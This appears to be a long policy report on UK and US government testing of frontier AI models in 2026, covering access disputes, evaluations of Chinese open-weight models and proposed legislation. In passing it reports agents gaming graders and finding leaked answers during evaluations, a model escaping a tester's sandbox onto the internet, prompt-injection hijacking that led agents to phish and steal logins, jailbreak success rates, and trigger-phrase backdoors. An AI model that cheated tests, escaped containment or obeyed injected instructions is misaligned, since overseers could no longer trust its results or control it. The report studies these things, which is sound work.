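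On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). Byrne complained that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce, and had waited almost two months for a response. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and copied his letter to Narayan.

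De Zoete's reply, as quoted in the press, also covered Mythos 5.1. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies and kept its long-standing arrangements for testing their models.

The written statement to Parliament by AISI's director is the best evidence that AISI did not have the model. De Zoete reported who had access but not why Anthropic, or the US government, had limited it to organisations in the US. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, and nothing in the quoted passages contradicts that.

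He also argued that AISI could manage without any one model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and Mint quotes his view that its relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". He is partly right, because if several companies reach similar abilities within months of each other, ministers can learn roughly what the others can do from a test of one model. But safeguards vary a great deal between companies, as AISI's own research found, and so does the way models behave when left to work alone. AISI could not learn from testing Astra whether Mythos 5.1 was as prone as Mythos 5 to go out of bounds.

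### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, then headed by Sean Cairncross. Two days earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met President Trump in New York during a trip on which he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety.

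Politico's two sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, were anonymous, as was the British official who confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had declined to comment to Bloomberg, that Anthropic had declined to comment to Politico and that the White House had not replied to either outlet. The request is therefore well supported by people in both governments, but nobody involved has confirmed it on the record. Its date is also unknown. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying, and cited Mythos 5.1. If the request explains Anthropic's handling of that model, it was made no later than the end of August.

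The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Officials played down the request's effect. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access generally, as Reuters pointed out in an October report in The Indian Express.

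The American official told Politico that the White House wanted US agencies to see the models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

The second claim is hard to reconcile with the reported testing of GPT-6 Astra. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro in September that AISI had tested the model before its public release. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The policy could still have applied to Astra if American agencies had finished with the model before AISI received it. Alternatively, the White House may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

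### The case for an American head start

The American reason is a serious one for a model like Mythos 5.1. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each extra organisation that holds it before engineers fix those flaws adds some risk of theft or misuse. AISI's July incident could have strengthened this argument, though no official is reported to have cited it.

That reason is weaker for a model that is about to go on sale worldwide. Anyone with an account will be able to use the model within days, so withholding it from AISI until then mainly prevents AISI from telling the company what is wrong with the model's safeguards. American users benefit from that work too, as they did when AISI helped OpenAI strengthen its protections in 2025.

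Britain argued that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. This supports testing models in both countries at once, as the two institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but it does not address the American concern about who sees a dangerous model first.

The longer the US head start, the less time AISI has with a model before launch. Under the June order's voluntary framework, the US government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Nobody has publicly linked the request to this framework, but both put the US government first. If US agencies use all 30 days, AISI gets 12 days with a model that is ready six weeks before its public launch. It gets none with a model that is ready only 30 days before, even though the White House has not refused it access.

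AISI would then do its work after launch, when a company can still fix its safeguards but users already have the model. The government would also have less warning.

### The announcement of 12 October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. LBC repeated the account the next day in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Reuters also relayed it, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), but got no reply from spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic.

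Narayan confirmed part of it on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said that AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", and that the government had worked with Washington and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's report, wrote that he credited the gathering with helping to secure the breakthrough.

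"Retain" is a careful word, because it avoids admitting that AISI had lost anything. The one model he named is also weak evidence of a reversal. Gemini 4 Argon is Google's, and the request that Politico reported concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind had also cooperated with AISI in 2024 when its rivals did not, so AISI might have received Argon whatever the White House decided about the other two companies. Still, no customer could use the model. Google had announced it on 30 September and planned to restrict it to a vetted group of cyber-security experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

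When journalists asked Narayan how long the access would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. His answer was unusually frank for a minister announcing a success, and it suggests that he had no binding commitment to cite.

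He also wanted Britain to develop more of its own technology. In June the government had put its spending on this at £1.6 billion, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. That money may eventually give Britain more bargaining power, but it does not give AISI access to the American models that British companies and attackers are using now.

### Which models went untested

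Only one model is known to have reached its users without AISI having had it first. The position of several others is unclear.

| Model | Release | Did AISI have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | Yes | A minister, in the Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, American partners only | No | De Zoete's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | From 3 September | Yes | De Zoete's letter and the Cabinet Office |
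| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Unknown | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Unknown | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Announced 30 September, restricted | Unclear, but under test by 12 October | Narayan's speech |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Mid-November | Yes | OpenAI |

The three models launched on 22 September are the most likely additions to the list of untested models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, mentioned their launch alongside the request and called it the second blow to AISI that month. But the companies launched them two days before the request became public, and neither AISI nor the companies have said whether AISI had tested them. AISI may have tested them as usual if it received them before the White House made its request, or if the request covered only the most dangerous models.

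The length of the interruption is just as uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put it at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but the policy must have started before Politico heard of it. The time from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's speech was 41 days, which is a better estimate if the White House was behind Anthropic's decision. The gap may be longer still for Mythos 5.1 itself, since no public statement appears to show that AISI ever received it.

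### What has happened since

The clearest sign of recovery came on 1 December, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So one of the two companies named in the request has since given AISI early access to a new model, without the usual safeguards against hacking.

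Nothing similar is public for Anthropic. AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Results for a new Mythos model would show that Anthropic's restriction to American organisations no longer applies to AISI.

The government has given AISI a larger diplomatic role. On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement on four "guardrails", including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He wants to conclude it during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and was offering companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered its expertise to other countries. The larger role could make AISI more useful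 to the companies, which would prefer one respected tester to many. It could also make the White House more cautious, because Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", and officials who worry about foreign access may not want AISI to share what it learns more widely.

Companies can turn down Burnham's proposal. AISI took the same position on the day of Narayan's speech, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It also named the American centre among its technical partners, so cooperation between the two bodies had evidently survived the White House request. It is unclear whether the American centre had any say in the request, or would carry out the reviews that AISI had to wait for.

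### A tester that depends on two decisions

Before 2026, whenever AISI did not get access to a model, the reason lay with a company, and AISI could improve its chances by testing faster or being more useful. Neither would have helped in September 2026, because the obstacle seems to have been another government's view of who should get access first. AISI already had more money and staff than any comparable body and had recently broken through the safeguards of the best-defended models.

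The companies had strong reasons to go along with that view. After the June suspension of Anthropic's models, an informal request could have nearly the same effect as an order. A British law requiring companies to give AISI access to a model before selling it in Britain would influence companies that want British customers, but it would be much harder to apply to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain.

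Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill, such as helping to set requirements for private British firms that test AI. That would make AISI more resilient, but it would also take scarce technical staff away from testing frontier models, the work that gives AISI's advice most of its value.

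The terms of the restored access are not public. It is unclear whether AISI can test models at the same time as American agencies or only after them, whether it gets models that companies supply only to American organisations, and whether the White House has to give notice before it changes its mind. Cairncross, whose office reportedly made the September request, lost his post in November. His successor could repeat the request, and AISI might again find out only when a model failed to arrive.

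## Tests of models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers can start when they like and publish without the developer's consent. By contrast, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the institute had no other way to get it. In 2026 the most capable open-weight models came from Chinese developers, and CAISI assessed several of them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later (CAISI, 2026). It published the results nine days after that, although officials had told it in June to pause its public reports.

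### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI published its assessment of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software and hacking.

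The security findings were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

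CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives DeepSeek's rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models. The ratio is large partly because the American rate is so low.

That December, CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had added questions to its test, so these figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's.

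The next two assessments measured how many months Chinese models trailed American ones. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre matched that model's overall ability with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table gives some of the scores from the GLM-5.2 assessment, in per cent.

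| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking flaws in Chrome's software) | 21.4 | not available | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
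| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models.

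### How scores become months

CAISI combines its benchmark results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

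In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high, so if it solved a task half the time, V4 Pro would be expected to solve it about 7% of the time. CAISI plots the scores against release dates and draws a trend line through each country's best models to estimate the lag.

A single ability score hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one set of mathematics problems but solved fewer than half as many of the hacking exercises. The measured lag therefore depends on which subjects CAISI includes and how it weights them. In the V4 Pro assessment, it weighted its five subjects equally.

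### Disputes over tests and prices

Results can depend heavily on whether a test is public or private. GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has kept private. Private tests are harder to game, but outsiders have more trouble checking the results.

An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern. Open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests and by four to six on public ones. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro is therefore near the top of the published estimates but not implausible.

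CAISI also changed its tests between the two assessments. In May it included abstract reasoning puzzles, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. In July it left them out, so part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may be due to this change.

The cost findings depend even more on which models are compared. In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, based on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini. By May 2026 the result had reversed, with DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that were clearly weaker or clearly more expensive per token.

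AISI compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found a much larger difference in cost. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Replacing a top American model from the previous autumn with V4 Pro could save more than 95%, though V4 Pro costs about as much as a small American model.

### Whether the reports serve trade policy

Some critics thought the 2025 assessment was political. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called it a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that it contained no evidence of spyware, backdoors or stolen data. NIST's summary does not claim to have found any. The complaint applies better to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests showed that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, which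 is a good reason for a company to be careful with them, but much of what Lutnick said went beyond that.

The Commerce Department also has an interest in the outcome. It runs export controls, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* cites an Axios report that the department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a register of restricted foreign firms. CAISI says it does this work because the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. It also says it committed to its set of tests for V4 Pro before seeing the scores.

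Several of CAISI's findings favor Chinese models, which would be odd if it were campaigning against Chinese products. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, on seven of eight benchmarks. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

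The bias more likely lies in which models the public learns about. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had left xAI's Grok out of the comparison, although others had found that Grok produced misinformation and hateful language. Since June 2026 CAISI has apparently published nothing comparable about American models on their own. A business reading its reports would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese products than about those of American ones.

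CAISI may also have dropped a subject for political reasons. Its GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on political content, although the Action Plan specifically asked for evaluations of Chinese models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test for this in future (Khanna, 2026). It is unclear why the section was dropped, but dropping it would be strange if the reports were simply propaganda against China.

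The measurements also don't seem to settle much in Washington. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet officials talk as though China were about to win. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and good enough. By that argument, a model can be a problem even while it is eight months behind.

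### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

AISI asked a narrower question in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, with ten runs. It then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release of the closed models and that of the open ones.

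On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, which makes the four-month figure more credible.

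V4 Pro fits the range less well. It matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had few such tests and could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or long-term planning ability.

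AISI warned against extending the estimate to other abilities, since it had tested only hacking. It also wrote that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent leaps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its tests probably understated the open models' hacking ability slightly, because it had not tuned its tools to them.

A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leading one can handle tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. The lag also gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can get the same ability without safeguards.

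### Agents that cheat

Comparing models' scores is fair only if the models got them without cheating. In December 2025 CAISI published a study of how agents cheat in evaluations. It explained that an agent that can run programs or search the internet has many ways to get a right answer without the skill being tested. In what CAISI calls solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task properly.

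CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search the records of its own past tests, and found examples of both. Staff checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI had collected the records for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts in each benchmark, so the examples do not show which models cheat most. It argued that testers who read only a sample of records may miss rare behaviour, and encouraged others to publish how they review theirs. It returned to the subject in 2026 in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

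This work is better evidence of CAISI's skill than any ranking of Chinese models, because its staff were looking for errors in their own results. It came seven months before AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. However, CAISI's published tables do not show how much cheating, if any, remains in the scores.

### What the weights add and what they lack

Testers who have a model's weights can check their own set-up thoroughly. CAISI repeated some of Z.ai's published tests of GLM-5.2 and got matching results, which ruled out an obvious fault in the way it was running the model. Others can also check CAISI's work. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own hacking tests and described them in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The non-profit SaferAI also evaluated it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.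 On safety, it didn’t*.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the model can remove them. CAISI acknowledged that its safeguard results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. The American models in the comparison had their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The comparison fairly reflects what a user of each model would get, but it is weak evidence of which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

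Testers who download a model's weights do not get the developer's internal information about it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers their policies, design details and, in Anthropic's case, a list of known weaknesses. Z.ai published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards that CAISI could compare with its own. The House report warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. For example, a model trained to misbehave only in response to a particular phrase would pass every test that did not contain the phrase. CAISI did not look for such hidden behaviour in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

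Testers who wait for the weights also lose the chance to influence the release, since nobody can recall or repair downloaded copies. UK AISI and CAISI partly avoided this problem with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

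The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so small differences between scores deserve little weight. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attacking.

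The institutes had no power to delay the release of the weights, and four days would have left Moonshot little time to change the model. Khanna wrote that in August Kimi K3 escaped from another tester's isolated environment onto the open internet.

Z.ai later allowed more time for testing. It released the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is unclear whether the UK or US institute was among those partners.

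## Proposals for legal powers, larger budgets and outside auditors

In June 2026 American officials took Anthropic's models offline and were not required to consult the government's own testers. In September AISI did not get access to an Anthropic model, which no law required the company to supply. Legislators in both countries want to give government testing a firmer legal basis, and the companies have offered to admit outside auditors and evaluators. The European Union already has compulsory powers that Britain and the United States lack.

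### Two bills for the American centre

No law sets out the centre's duties, so a Commerce Secretary can change them with a statement, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the duties into law and authorise up to $20 million for them. Transformer reports that the bill would also order a study of whether the centre needs more money and powers, and whether it should leave NIST for another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department.

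A legal basis would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre, and the added stability might help it recruit. But the bill would have made little difference in June 2026, because it mostly lets the centre continue its present work. Lutnick could still have suspended Fable 5 without reading the centre's results, and companies could still have declined to supply their models. Officials could probably also have stopped the centre's public reports, unless the final text required the centre to publish them.

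The $20 million is only a ceiling, because an authorisation permits spending but the money comes from a separate appropriation. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised, as it did for NIST after the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The centre could therefore gain its legal basis and still receive $10 million a year.

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would also license and supervise independent verification organisations to carry out private audits. Every frontier developer would have to hire one to audit its models, but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

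The draft would ease the shortage of testers, because private firms can pay market salaries and hire faster than the government. It would also prevent a developer from refusing all outside scrutiny. But much like the centre in June, the auditors would have knowledge that nobody had to act on. The centre would also have to write the licence conditions, vet applicants and check their audits. A team of about 30 could hardly do this and keep testing models, so the scheme depends on Congress providing most of the $100 million.

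The argument for moving the centre out of the Commerce Department is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing for danger. According to Transformer, some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, War has experience of military uses, and State has experience of diplomacy. The Great American AI Act would leave the centre under the Commerce Secretary, so the conflict would remain. Moving it to the War Department would remove the conflict, but could make it harder for the centre to publish its findings or to work with Anthropic, which has been in dispute with the Pentagon.

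The Science Committee debated and amended the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June. In July the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft that nobody had introduced. Its clause overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats, and Transformer thought this had all but ended the draft's chances in the present Congress. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately, and the audit scheme could return now that the November midterm elections are over.

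Neither text appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. President Trump may also be reluctant to support one. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV.

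### Parliament's calls for a British law

British parliamentary committees have been asking for firmer rules since 2024. In a House of Lords debate that November, a member of the Communications and Digital Committee said it had called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). The member added that the rules should be proportionate and should not shut out smaller or open-source developers.

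The House of Commons science committee made a milder proposal, asking the next government to name any developers that had refused AISI access to models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Naming them would need no legislation, but ministers have only partly disclosed which models AISI can access. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under test but did not list them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Publicity alone may not achieve much. The press named Anthropic within days of the launch of Mythos 5.1, but AISI still does not appear to have received the model.

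The most detailed proposal comes from the committee chaired by Liam Byrne, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 13 October 2026 it questioned employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report followed on 18 November.

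The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, there is no statutory power to access models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee praised AISI's expertise but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which AISI expected to be vulnerable to further jailbreaks, came close to such a disagreement.

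The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the system described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

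Keeping the regulator separate from AISI is meant to preserve AISI's frank exchanges with companies. British aviation has a similar division, in which one body investigates accidents without assigning blame and another regulates airlines. Whether this would work for AI would depend on whether the bill let the regulator demand AISI's files. If it did, companies would soon be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

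The proposed powers would have helped with a model like GPT-5.6, because OpenAI wanted to sell it in Britain and the regulator could have made the company wait. They would probably not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, beyond Britain's legal reach, make most of the leading models. The powers would also have limited effect on open-weight models from abroad, since anyone in Britain could download them from a foreign website.

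A British law could also conflict with a White House request to withhold a model. After what happened to Anthropic in June, the developer would probably follow the request and postpone its British launch. The law would still make the American policy harder to maintain, because it would give companies a legal reason to object and British customers a reason to complain.

The bill would also have to define a dangerous model, which is the first of the committee's ten gaps. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Even an agreed risk is hard to turn into a legal threshold. For example, a law might restrict any model that could complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. No model had done so with fewer than 30 million tokens, so whether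 a model was restricted could depend on how much computing the testers used.

The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027. Ministers do not appear to have introduced a bill on frontier AI. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out his plans on 30 November, the only bill 10 Downing Street named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill tightens security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It gives AISI no power over the companies that build AI models. Burnham also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

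The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not publicly asked for such powers. In October it wrote that it wanted to help developers establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Its statement that it was not seeking to mandate requirements describes its own role and does not mean that it opposes a law. AISI is part of a government department, so it would be unlikely to campaign for legislation that ministers had not backed.

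### What the directors told the Prime Minister

On 29 November, AISI's two directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. The directors believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain" about this (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

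According to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc., the letter draws on AISI's three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Under human supervision, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that many of these figures were the companies' own estimates, and thought that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

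The letter's most important point about access concerns models that companies use internally. Companies increasingly use their strongest models in their own laboratories months before releasing them, and may never release some of them, so governments may learn late what the models can do. AISI's early access has mostly come shortly before a launch. If a company's agents have already spent months writing its software and running its experiments, a test at that stage comes too late to catch mistakes the agents have built into the next model. AISI would have no occasion to test a model that the company never launched.

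In response, the directors reportedly proposed voluntary standards, and AISI planned to publish drafts within weeks. The drafts will cover monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Downing Street wants details of the standards ready for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The reported passages contain no request for legal powers or money. AISI had less need for money after the additional £120 million in the Budget.

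The directors wrote that each developer decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its own limits. Voluntary standards would solve only part of this problem. A common standard would set the same limits for every developer, but it would not give AISI the right to check whether developers comply. The committee's bill would give it that right, because its powers would apply during a model's development as well as at its release.

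### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the European Commission powers that neither institute has. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses one. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before its release.

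Enforcement can proceed in stages:

- The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including to source code.
- It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
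- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

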